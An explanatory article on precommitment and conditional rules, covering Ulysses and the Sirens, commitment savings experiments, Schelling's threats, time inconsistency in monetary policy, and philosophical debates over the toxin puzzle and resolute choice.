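# Precommitment to conditional rules: how agents bind future decisions and when the binding holds

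## What it means to bind a future decision

Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. A saver does it by locking money away until December, and a legislature does it by writing a debt limit into law. Much of the theory concerns conditional commitments, which take the form "if X happens, we will do Y." Central banks make announcements of this form about interest rates, and AI companies have made them about when they would stop developing a model. Economists, game theorists and philosophers have all worked on the same problem, which is that whoever made the announcement may no longer want to do Y once X has happened.

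The standard illustration comes from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. In Samuel Butler's 1900 prose translation, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song is deadly to sailors. He wants to hear the song and survive it, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him upright to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. When the Sirens sing, he signals to the men to let him go, and two of them add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men untie him.

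Ulysses made a **commitment**, which is a step an agent takes now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out a stricter definition from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which an agent commits herself if her act today leaves her tomorrow with only some of the options she would otherwise have had, and if binding herself is easier than doing the right thing tomorrow unaided. This fits Ulysses's rope, but it fits less well a dieter who bets a friend $100 that he will keep to his diet, because he can still eat cake. The broader definition covers him too, because eating cake would now cost him $100.

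If Ulysses had waited until he heard the singing to decide what to do, he would have been using **discretion**, which means choosing whatever looks best at each moment, without being bound by an earlier promise.

**Credibility** is the degree to which others expect the agent to carry out the commitment. Ulysses hardly needed any, because the rope would have held him whether or not the Sirens believed in it. Governments and firms usually do need it, because their commitments work only if others act on them beforehand. For example, a government's vow never to pay ransom will deter kidnappers only if they believe it. *Time Consistency*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, uses this example and argues that a bare promise lacks credibility until some institution or practice penalizes breaking it.

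Ulysses' own crew made such a promise on the evening of the day they passed the Sirens, when they swore to leave the sun-god's cattle alone. They kept the oath while their grain and wine lasted, but contrary winds held them on the island for a month and the food ran out. Eurylokhos, who had tightened the ropes, then persuaded the others to slaughter the best cows while Ulysses slept. Breaking the oath carried a penalty, and Eurylokhos explicitly weighed it. He said that if the god sank the ship in revenge, he would rather drown at once than starve slowly.

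### A commitment as a contract

*Rules versus Discretion* (Barro, 1984) gives the definition most economists use. A commitment amounts to a binding contract that specifies in advance what someone will do, possibly depending on outside circumstances. Under discretion, a person promises only to do whatever best serves his objectives when the time comes. Discretion is therefore a special case of a contract, one whose terms restrict nothing.

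Older advocates of rules distrusted the policymaker's knowledge or motives, so their argument gave an intelligent and well-meaning policymaker no reason to accept any restriction. Barro credits Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 work with overturning this view by showing that even a benevolent policymaker will want to be able to make binding promises. The reason is time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today can stop being best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. The useful question about rules is then which restrictions to write into the contract.

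A **contingent rule** is a contract of the form "if condition X occurs, do Y", which the agent fixes before anyone knows whether X will occur. A rule with several conditions can bind as tightly as a rule with none, provided that people can tell whether X has really occurred or the agent is only claiming so as an excuse. Barro thinks this is often hard to tell.

Any such rule has six parts, whether or not its author has written them all down. They are easy to see in a savings account that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006).

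| Part of the rule | What it settles | The Green Bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which condition calls for the response | The arrival of a month, or of a balance, that the client chose at the start |
| Response | What happens then | The bank releases the money, having refused all withdrawals until that point |
| Judge | Who decides whether the trigger has occurred | The bank |
| Escape clause | What suspends the rule | A medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, each with a document to prove it |
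| Amendment | Who may change the rule | Nobody, once the client has chosen |
| Cost of breach | What the agent loses by breaking the rule | The question barely arises, since the client cannot get at the money |

The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so clients gained nothing from it except the restriction. Even so, 202 of the 710 clients who received the offer took it. After twelve months, average balances among everyone with the offer had risen by 81 percentage points relative to the control group. (Ashraf and colleagues allow that some of this may come from labelling the money for a purpose, rather than from the lock.)

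Small differences in a commitment's terms can affect how firmly it binds. Of the 202 clients, 140 chose to lock their savings until a set date and 62 until they reached a set amount. Ashraf and colleagues suspect that the amount is more binding, because a client who stops depositing before reaching it can never withdraw the money. But a client could get around this by briefly borrowing the missing sum from a friend, showing the bank a full balance and withdrawing everything. The researchers found no sign that anyone did this.

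The last row of the table looks different when the agent keeps the option but has to pay to use it. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account into which they paid for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, a modest effect that persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. A penalty can also be too low to deter people from defaulting. In another Philippine trial, *When Commitment Fails*, clients set their own penalty for missing an instalment, and 55 percent defaulted and paid it.

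The six parts also help answer a question that Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, likes to ask graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The captain who gave the first order is the same one who now wants to cancel it. The amendment rule settles this, because Ulysses had told the men beforehand to tie him tighter if he tried to change the order. But he included no escape clause, so if the ship had caught fire, the crew, with wax in their ears, would have kept tying him tighter.

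### Threats and promises

Ulysses wanted to control himself, but many contingent rules are meant to change what somebody else does. The main source on these is Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that you will do something if a certain event occurs, even though you would plainly prefer not to if it did. If you tell a trespasser that you will call the police, you are only warning him, since you would want to call them anyway. Telling him that you will shoot is a threat because you would rather not do it.

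A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can normally hold you to it or release you from it. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because a company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Suppose a kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to let his victim go. The victim would gladly promise silence, and both would be better off if he could bind himself to it, but he has no way to do so. The kidnapper may kill him because the victim would still be free to talk after his release.

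People have to carry out a promise when it succeeds, but a threat only when it fails. A borrower whose promise secures a loan, for example, then has to repay it. Anyone who promises more than necessary therefore has to deliver the excess every time the promise works. An oversized threat that works adds no such burden, so it is tempting to threaten something enormous.

### Why fewer options can be better

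An agent who is alone, and whose preferences will not change, can never gain by deleting an option, since he could simply ignore it. Deleting one can help only if someone else will react to the deletion or the agent will later want something different. The two-move game below illustrates this, using Schelling's structure with names and some of the numbers filled in. A challenger moves first and either holds back or presses a claim. A defender sees this and either stays peaceful or fights.

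```
Challenger
 |-- holds back --> Defender
 |                    |-- stays peaceful : challenger  0, defender  1
 |                    |-- fights         : challenger  0, defender  0
 |
 |-- presses -----> Defender
                      |-- gives way      : challenger  1, defender  0
                      |-- fights         : challenger -2, defender -4
```

Backward induction is the way to solve such a game. As Turocy and von Stengel (2003) describe it in *Game Theory*, one finds the best choice at each of the last moves, takes those choices as given, and works back to the beginning. If the challenger has pressed, the defender gets 0 by giving way and −4 by fighting, so he gives way. If the challenger has held back, the defender gets 1 from peace and 0 from a fight, so he stays peaceful. The challenger can work this out in advance. Holding back brings him 0 and pressing brings him 1, so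 he presses, and the defender ends up with 0.

If we delete the branch in which the defender gives way, pressing leads to a fight and a payoff of −2 for the challenger. The challenger therefore holds back, and the defender gets 1 without having to fight. Losing the option to give way makes the defender better off by 1.

If the defender merely announces that he will fight, the payoffs in the tree don't change, and backward induction gives the same answer as before. He has to change the tree, either by deleting the branch where he gives way or by attaching a penalty to it. For instance, he could stake money with a third party that he will not give way. The penalty has to exceed 4, the loss from fighting. With a penalty of 5, giving way brings −5 and fighting brings −4, so he would fight, the challenger holds back, and the defender never pays. With a penalty of 3, he would still rather give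 way. The challenger sees that and presses, and the defender ends with −3, worse off than if he had made no commitment. The crew's oath about the cattle also failed because the penalty for breaking it was too small.

Binding a future decision depends on who moves when and what the other side knows by then. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that the usual mathematical descriptions of games in the 1950s tended to suppress those features, and that Schelling's examples led the field to develop better descriptions.

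The enormous threat is less attractive if it might fail. Suppose that with probability 1/4 the challenger presses regardless, because he never got the message or because the defender has misjudged what he wants. A firm commitment to fight is then worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−4) = −0.25 to the defender, which is less than the 0 he gets by staying silent. Schelling's remedy is to threaten only a chance of fighting. If the defender commits to fight with probability *p*, pressing is worth (1 − *p*) − 2*p* to the challenger, which is negative when *p* exceeds 1/3. At *p* = 0.4 the threat still deters a challenger who has heard and understood it, and the defender's expected payoff rises to 0.35. A defender who is unsure whether his threat will deter the challenger should therefore make it only slightly larger than deterrence requires.

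### Forecasts, intentions and goals

A firm that writes "we will delay the launch if the tests go badly" may be making a commitment, predicting its own behaviour, reporting a decision or describing a hope, because "will" can express all of these. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to the firm if the tests go badly and it launches on schedule.

Verbeek retells the Ulysses story with a commuter who walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. Suppose he tells a colleague that he will be home by seven. If this is a forecast and he spends the evening in the bar, he was mistaken but has not broken a commitment. If it is an intention, he has made a decision, but he can still change his mind at the door of the bar. Elster would say that he must also do something like take a different street home, because when the time comes people choose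 what they then prefer. Verbeek holds instead that the decision itself can give him a reason to walk past the bar. Even if Verbeek is right, an outsider such as the colleague can see which street the commuter takes but not how firmly he has decided.

Goals are the easiest to mistake for commitments because the two often appear in the same document. The Green Bank encouraged each client to name a purpose for the savings, and nearly half named a celebration, such as Christmas or a birthday. The bank wrote the purpose on the account form and on a "Commitment Savings Certificate" for the client to keep. But the binding rules covered only withdrawals, so a client who opened an account and never made another deposit had broken no rule.

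## Why the best plan today stops being the best choice later

A Green Bank client might lock up her savings until December because she expects to want the money sooner than she now thinks wise. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when people should expect this of themselves. He showed that someone who chooses the best way to spread his spending over the coming years, but is free to reconsider later, will generally abandon the plan even if his means and desires turn out exactly as he foresaw.

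### Why a person revises his own plan

Strotz explained this change by how people weigh future pleasures, using the example of drinking champagne on September 26. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, it matters as much when he thinks about it in March as in August. But if the weight he gives it depends on how far away it is, that weight will probably rise as the day gets closer, and a plan he made in March may look wrong by September.

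Suppose a saver can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31. She weights a payoff by 1 if it comes today, 0.8 if it comes tomorrow, 0.50 if it comes in 30 days and 0.49 if it comes in 31 days. Today the $100 is worth 50 to her and the $110 is worth 53.9, so she plans to wait for the $110. By day 30 she has learned nothing new, but the $100 is now worth 100 to her and the $110 only 88, so she changes her mind and takes the $100.

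Strotz found one exception, in which each further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same **discount factor** *k*, a number between 0 and 1. The saver then compares 100 with 110*k*, whether she chooses today or on day 30, because the thirty days of delay shrink both sums equally. She waits if *k* = 0.95 and takes the $100 if *k* = 0.5, but she doesn't change her mind in either case. **Time inconsistency** therefore comes from a rate of impatience that varies with how far away the rewards are, not from impatience alone.

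Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing rewards that come soon, and that parents and social pressure train them out of it to varying degrees. He saw signs of this tendency in the US Army's practice of offering volunteers a furlough that began the day they enlisted, which appealed to men who wanted the security of army life but did not want it yet.

A person who knows this about himself can precommit, or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz himself precommitted by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. He concluded that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

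### A government whose goals never change

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a government's best plan can stop being its best choice later even with a constant discount factor, which would be enough to keep Strotz's saver to his plan. They assumed a government that has a fixed objective everyone shares and knows the size and timing of the effects of its actions. The older case for rules gave such a government no reason to accept one because, as Fischer (1988) explains in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, it could follow any good rule by choice and stay free to change course. Kydland and Prescott argued that this freedom affects what people do today, because they act on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

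Kydland and Prescott's best-known example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, the government will want to protect them. Suppose 100 households would each gain $10,000 from living by the river, floods would do $50,000 of damage to each unprotected house, and a levee would cost taxpayers $3 million (the numbers are invented). Once the houses are built, spending $3 million to prevent $5 million of damage is the right decision. The households can foresee this, so they build. They gain $1 million in total, but the levee costs $3 million, leaving society $2 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If they had known there would be no levee, none of them would have risked $50,000 to gain $10,000. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the plain would also prevent this.

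Patents have the same structure. Once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if a government did this every time, people would soon invent less. Few people would seriously propose such a policy. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of a temporary monopoly. Kydland and Prescott objected that economists reasoned this way about patents but advised governments to manage the economy by choosing whatever looked best at each moment.

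Taxes on savings show how much a government can lose when it cannot bind itself. Chari's *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (1988) describes an economy in which people first decide how much to store and later decide how much to work. The government has to raise a fixed sum and would like to keep taxes on wages low because they discourage work. Suppose $100 of stored goods grows to $125. A government that can bind itself will announce a 20 percent tax on the stored goods, which raises $25 and leaves savers with $100, just enough to make storing worthwhile. A government that cannot bind itself will take the whole $125 once the goods are stored, because the tax can no longer discourage people from storing them. People foresee this and store nothing, so the government has to raise the full sum from wages.

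Chari distinguishes this from Strotz's problem. Strotz's saver changes how he ranks the same two dates, while the government in the tax example wants the same thing throughout. The government's problem arises because there is more than one decision maker. Strotz came close to this view when he compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate.

### The two conditions

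Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, reduces the problem to two conditions. People's expectations about future policy must affect what they choose now, and those choices must have an external effect, meaning they help or harm others.

Kydland and Prescott's mathematics shows why it takes both. Call private choices in the first period *x*₁ and government policy in the second period *g*₂. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ has already happened, so the government looks only at what *g*₂ will do from then on. A government choosing *g*₂ in advance would take account of one more term:

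```
(effect of g2 on x1)  ×  (effect of x1 on social welfare)
```

If this product is zero, the two governments choose the same policy. The effect of *g*₂ on *x*₁ is zero when people ignore future policy. The effect of a small change in *x*₁ on welfare is zero when people bear all the consequences of their own choices, because they have already picked the *x*₁ that suits them best. On the flood plain neither effect is zero, because households build expecting a levee that other people will pay for.

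The external effect also explains how conflict can arise in a society where everyone seems to want the same thing. Stokey points out that people agree less than they seem to, because their interests are symmetric but not identical. Every taxpayer would prefer an empty flood plain to a full one, but each would also like to be the only household with a river view and a levee.

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the best plan stops being the best choice even though the policymaker considers the effect of each decision on the whole future. This happens because later policymakers have no incentive to consider how people's expectations of their decisions affected earlier behaviour.

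### The inflation model, step by step

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation, but the version most economists learn comes from Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). In that model, only unexpected inflation affects employment. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on expected inflation. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people. If inflation matches expectations, unemployment settles at what economists call its natural rate.

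Even a benevolent policymaker may want unemployment to be below its natural rate, because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt, so the government can repay it with lower taxes. Barro and Gordon calculated that with about $1 trillion of US public debt outstanding in 1981, one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, compared with about $8 billion in total revenue from creating money that year.

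They wrote the policymaker's loss, which it wants to make as small as possible, as

```
L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πe)
```

Here π is inflation, πe is the inflation people expect, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers. The term (*a*/2)π² is the loss from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The term *b*(π − πe) is the benefit from unexpected inflation, which reduces the total loss.

Under **discretion**, people form their expectations first, and the policymaker then treats πe as fixed. Raising inflation slightly adds *a*π per unit to the cost and *b* per unit to the benefit, so the policymaker raises it until *a*π = *b*, which gives π = *b*/*a* whatever people expected. People can do this calculation too, so they expect *b*/*a* from the start. Inflation then matches expectations, so the benefit term is zero and the loss is *b*²/(2*a*).

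Under a binding rule, the policymaker chooses inflation before people form their expectations, and people believe it will keep to that rate. Whatever rate it chooses, πe equals π, and the benefit term is therefore zero. Only the cost of inflation remains, so the policymaker sets inflation at 0, and the loss is 0.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, discretion leads to inflation of 2. The table gives the loss for each combination of what people expect and what the policymaker does.

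| | Inflation turns out to be 0 | Inflation turns out to be 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0 | 0 (the rule) | −2 (a successful surprise) |
| People expect 2 | 4 | 2 (discretion) |

The loss is 2 under discretion and 0 under the rule. Inflation matches expectations in both cases, so the extra inflation under discretion does not raise output or reduce unemployment.

The difference between 0 and −2 in the top row is the **temptation**. A policymaker whom people trust to deliver zero inflation can gain 2 by breaking that trust. This would be the best outcome of all, since the surprise corrects some of the damage done by taxes, but it requires people to keep being fooled. In the bottom row, people expect inflation of 2. The policymaker cannot escape by delivering 0 for one period, because that causes an unexpected slump and raises the loss to 4. The policymaker therefore does better by choosing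 2 rather than 0, whatever people expect.

If people expected 1, the policymaker would still choose 2, so their expectation would be wrong. In a single round of the model, 2 is the only expectation that comes true under discretion. When the same policymaker and public interact repeatedly, fear of losing its reputation can lead the policymaker to choose something better. A government can also delegate the decision to someone with different incentives.

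### Can a central bank simply decline?

The most direct objection is that central bankers also understand what this table shows. McCallum (1996), in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, accepts that they would like lower unemployment. He suggests that officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would have preferred an average unemployment rate of 4.0–4.5 percent to one of 5.5–6.0 percent if it had brought no inflationary pressure. But thoughtful central bankers do not try to lower unemployment through surprises, because they know this will fail on average. McCallum had already argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that this restraint does not require them to give up flexibility, since a bank can respond to every recession and still keep average inflation low.

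This revives the argument, which Fischer describes as standard before 1977, that a policymaker with discretion can always choose to act as a good rule would require. The model gives reason to doubt it, because a policymaker who knows that surprises fail on average can still gain from one this year, when people have already signed their wage contracts. McCallum's central banker acts as though he could not affect the gap between actual and expected inflation. In the model, a binding rule removes his influence over that gap, whereas McCallum relies on the banker's good sense to make him act as if he had none.

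Still, good sense may achieve more than the one-period table suggests. Suppose people expect inflation of 2 and the bank starts delivering 0. In the first year its loss is 4 instead of 2. If one year convinces people, the loss in every later year is 0 instead of 2, so even a moderately patient bank would find this worthwhile. If convincing them takes ten years, the bank's current officials and their successors need to be much more patient. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly people learn and how long central bankers are willing to wait.

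McCallum argues that if central banks had to trade flexibility for commitment, countries with steadier inflation should have less steady output growth, and researchers had not found this pattern. But he admits that the finding fits equally well with a rival explanation from Mervyn King, then at the Bank of England, who assumed that central banks don't want to push unemployment below its natural rate.

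Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, took a position similar to King's. Woodford (1999), in *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?*, credits him with proposing that a central bank aim for the level of output consistent with stable prices, and no higher. In the model, this means setting *b* to zero, so inflation under discretion, *b*/*a*, is also zero and the bank needs no rule. By 2006, in *Monetary Policy Today*, Blinder considered the debate about inflation bias over, though he allowed that others might disagree.

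That answer requires central bankers to regard unusually low unemployment as a failure, which Blinder himself found hard to justify. US unemployment fell as low as 3.9 percent in the boom of the late 1990s, and he asked whether the country had suffered any loss from it. He also reports the economist Alex Cukierman's reply that the inflation bias returns if the bank penalizes low unemployment less than high unemployment. A bank that fears a slump, does not mind a boom and cannot be sure which is coming will stimulate the economy a little too much as insurance, and people will learn to expect it. Blinder thought this might be the best reason for treating low and high unemployment alike.

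### Did temptation cause the inflation of the 1970s?

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) aims to recommend rules and also to explain why inflation was persistently too high, and why central banks kept expanding the money supply when unemployment rose, even though everyone was rational. In this version of the model, the policymaker aims for an unemployment rate that is some fraction *k* of the natural rate. Inflation under discretion is then proportional to (1 − *k*) times the natural rate that people expect. When the natural rate rises, the policymaker has more to gain from surprise inflation. People know this, so inflation rises without unemployment falling.

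This lets the theory explain why inflation was so much worse in some decades than in others, even though the temptation is always there. Barro and Gordon's 1983 paper lists supply shocks and wars among the events that increase the benefit of surprise inflation. In the numerical example, if such an event raises *b* from 2 to 6, inflation under discretion also rises from 2 to 6, even if central bankers are as honest as before.

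The rival explanation is that policymakers made mistakes. Stokey thinks that many of the biggest policy blunders came from incompetence or pressure from interest groups, and she suggests that the inflation of the 1970s may have been a case of good intentions and bad judgement. McCallum compared actual US interest rates with the Taylor rule, a formula by the economist John Taylor that raises the interest rate when inflation or output is above target. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, the formula always gave a rate at least 3 percentage points higher than the actual one, and for a while in early 1980 the gap exceeded 10 points. The gap in Britain was larger still. McCallum says that some important central banks had not yet accepted in those years that inflation depended on monetary policy at all.

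Low interest rates alone do not show which explanation is right, since a central bank would have kept rates too low whether it gave in to temptation or misunderstood inflation. It would help to know what people with nothing to gain from a surprise believed at the time. Blinder (2024) makes this comparison for a later episode. The Federal Reserve did not start raising rates until March 2022, when inflation was already high, and its chair later admitted that this was too late. But as late as January 2022, private forecasters also expected core inflation, then over 5 percent, to fall to about 2¼ percent in 2023. Blinder concludes that a bad forecast caused the delay, not a structural problem at the bank. If private forecasters in the 1970s made the same errors as the central banks, that would count against the temptation account in the same way.

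A rule might have helped in the 1970s under either explanation. McCallum believes that following Taylor's formula would almost certainly have prevented the inflation. Stokey also argues that rules that are hard to change protect against misguided or short-sighted officials, which was part of the older case for rules. A rule meant to guard against bad judgement has to be based on a correct view of the economy, but the rule in Barro and Gordon's model is useful even when the policymaker's judgement is perfect.

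### A gain from commitment without the temptation

Suppose Blinder is right and central banks have no wish to push output above its normal level. Woodford showed that they would still gain from being able to bind themselves. The reason is that firms cannot change their prices all the time. A firm setting a price today has to think about how much other prices will rise while its own stays put, so expected future inflation raises inflation now. Woodford writes this as

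```
inflation now = κ × output gap + β × expected inflation next period + shock
```

The output gap is the difference between actual output and its normal level, κ is a positive number, and β is a discount factor slightly below 1. The shock temporarily pushes up prices. The bank wants to keep both inflation and the output gap near zero, so inflation averages zero even under discretion.

A two-period version shows where the gain comes from. Let κ and β both equal 1, let the loss in each period be inflation squared plus the output gap squared, and suppose that a shock of 1 hits only in the first period. Under discretion, the bank will set inflation and the gap to zero in the second period because the shock is over. People expect this, so the bank has to absorb the whole shock in the first period. Its smallest possible loss is 0.5, with inflation of 0.5 and an output gap of −0.5.

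Now suppose the bank promises to keep the economy slightly weak in the second period, with an output gap of −0.2 and therefore inflation of −0.2. Firms that believe this raise their prices less in the first period, which cancels 0.2 of the shock. The bank can then hold first-period inflation to 0.4 with a gap of −0.4.

| | First-period loss | Second-period loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
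| Promise, kept | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Promise, broken after firms believed it | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

By the second period, the promise has already had its effect. Keeping it means accepting a weak economy for no current reason, and the bank could save 0.08 by breaking it. If firms expect the bank to break the promise, the promise has no effect and the bank is back at 0.5. The bank faces time inconsistency even though it never wanted a boom.

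In Woodford's own many-period calculation, commitment lowers the expected loss from 0.84 under discretion to 0.65, a reduction of a little under a quarter. The variance of inflation falls from 0.71 to 0.51, but the variance of output rises slightly, from 2.75 to 2.86, because the bank holds output down for several quarters after each shock.

The best policy is therefore a **contingent rule** that depends on past conditions. If a shock has pushed prices up, the bank keeps the economy weak until they have come back down, even though the shock is over. Woodford shows that the bank can do this with a simple rule that keeps output below normal in proportion to how far the price level is above a fixed target. The Taylor rule misses this gain because it responds only to current conditions. A published price target also makes the promise easy to follow, since people who see prices above it know to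 expect them to fall. The gain depends on people believing the promise. Woodford cites simulations with a simplified version of a Bank of Canada model in which stabilizing the price level improved the trade-off between inflation and output, but only when people's expectations adjusted to the new policy.

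## Keeping to a plan when nothing outside enforces it

Woodford's central bank promises to keep the economy weak after a price shock, and it can gain by breaking the promise once firms have acted on it. A bank that always kept its promises simply because it had made them would not have this problem, provided firms knew that it did so. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can behave this way. They ask whether having adopted a rule is itself a reason to follow it when every other reason favors breaking it.

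### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Verbeek's commuter, who wants to be home by seven, faces a small version of this problem. Suppose he can take a short street that passes the bar or a long one that avoids it. The invented numbers below show how he rates each possible evening as he leaves the office, and how he would rate it at the door of the bar.

```
Office
 |-- long street ---------------------> home late        office  7, door 4
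 |-- short street --> Door of the bar
                       |-- walks past -> home by seven    office 10, door 6
                       |-- goes in ----> evening in bar   office  2, door 9
```

A **naive** chooser ignores the fact that his preferences will change. He wants the 10, so he sets off down the short street. At the door he compares 9 with 6 and goes in, so he gets the evening he rated at only 2 when he left the office.

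A **sophisticated** chooser foresees that he would end up in the bar if he took the short street, so he takes the long one and gets 7. Strotz called this consistent planning. The same foresight explains why people pay for commitment devices. At the office, this commuter would give up as much as 3 to have somebody lock the bar.

A **resolute** chooser takes the short street planning to walk past the bar, and then walks past it because that was the plan. He gets 10 and pays nobody. He also does better than the sophisticated chooser, who takes the long street, even by the preferences he has at the bar door, where he rates walking past at 6 and the long street at 4. But at the door he rates going in at 9, and it is hard to say why he should walk past instead.

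Elster doubts that anyone could pass up an option they prefer. Verbeek explains that this doubt rests on Elster's definition of preference, in which preferring one thing to another means choosing it when offered both. By that definition, a man who walks past the bar must have preferred to go home. But this settles by definition what looks like an empirical question, since people often seem to do what they planned while wanting to do something else.

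### The toxin puzzle

The commuter's trouble starts when his preferences change, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which preferences stay the same throughout. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

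Suppose that a day of illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000.

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

You would happily drink the toxin for $1 million. But by the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and either way you are better off not drinking. You already know this at midnight. If you plan to change your mind after the scan, you do not really intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. The inflation model has the same structure, with wage-setters in place of the scanner.

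In Kavka's story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests binding yourself with a contract under which, if you don't drink, everything you own goes to your least favourite political party, or a hitman kills you. Your daughter, a lawyer, points out that the billionaire's terms forbid such outside incentives and hypnosis. Promising yourself to drink would help only if you never released yourself from such promises.

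Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe. In his toxin puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, because you win the money for the intention alone.

He had reached a similar conclusion in a 1978 article on the paradoxes of deterrence. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would do terrible harm and no good. This intention is conditional, like a **contingent rule**, so a country that deters the attack never has to act on it. In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, a person who really forms the intention and keeps to it will certainly be ill.

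### Would a rational person drink it?

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that rationality requires drinking the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out their argument. They hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that serves them best overall, even if it doesn't pick the best act on every occasion. Someone who always picks the best act knows at midnight that they won't drink, so they get nothing, while someone who sticks to plans that were worth adopting gets $990,000. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that the second person reasons better.

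The obvious objection to drinking the toxin is that you would make yourself ill for nothing. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that an intention can be rational without making the intended act rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Derek Parfit in which a rational choice similarly leads to irrational behavior. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and begs the robber to go ahead and kill them. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. The man was rational to take the drug, even though it made him behave irrationally. A critic can likewise argue that resolve may be a useful disposition that sometimes makes people act irrationally.

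McClennen and Gauthier would reply that this assumes the view they reject, that each act must be judged on its own. They can add that their resolute agent, unlike the drugged man, understands what he is doing and can explain why people who reason as he does end up richer. Neither side can refute the other from the payoffs alone, because they agree on all of them.

Their argument does not support every plan equally. One test is whether carrying out the plan leaves the agent better off than if he had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes, since $990,000 is better than nothing. So does repaying a loan that the borrower could not have got without promising to repay. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because the defender in Schelling's game gets −4 if he fights and would have got 0 if he had never made the threat. Gauthier at first defended carrying out even failed threats, but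 later adopted this test and gave up that position. This kind of resolve therefore supports promises better than threats.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher, defends a milder kind of resolve. He thinks there is some rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that people should consider how they will see their choice when the plan is over. The commuter who goes into the bar will probably regret it in the morning, so he should walk past. But a millionaire who pours the toxin away has nothing to regret, which suggests that Bratman's test would not require anyone to drink it. In later work, Bratman suggested that there may be rational pressure on people to change their present preferences, so that they need not act against them.

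Bratman's view also covers people whose preferences never change. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can permanently turn it up one notch and receive $10,000. He can never feel the difference between one notch and the next, so turning it up always looks worthwhile, but the thousandth setting is agony. A plan to stop at a particular notch would spare him that agony if he kept to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he needs no plan, as long as he stops somewhere in good time and accepts that at least once he will pass up what looks best at that moment. That is true, but no single week gives him a special reason to stop, and with a plan he would at least have chosen one.

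Even if resolve is rational, it is hard to use it to influence other people, because they can't observe it directly. Kavka's billionaire has a scanner that detects intentions, but firms have to judge a central bank's resolve from other evidence, such as what the bank has done before.

### When the leaders change

All these arguments assume that whoever carries out the plan also adopted it. In politics this is often false. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) had treated self-binding as something both individuals and societies do. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, says that a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind about constitutions: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He adds that Ulysses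 tied himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

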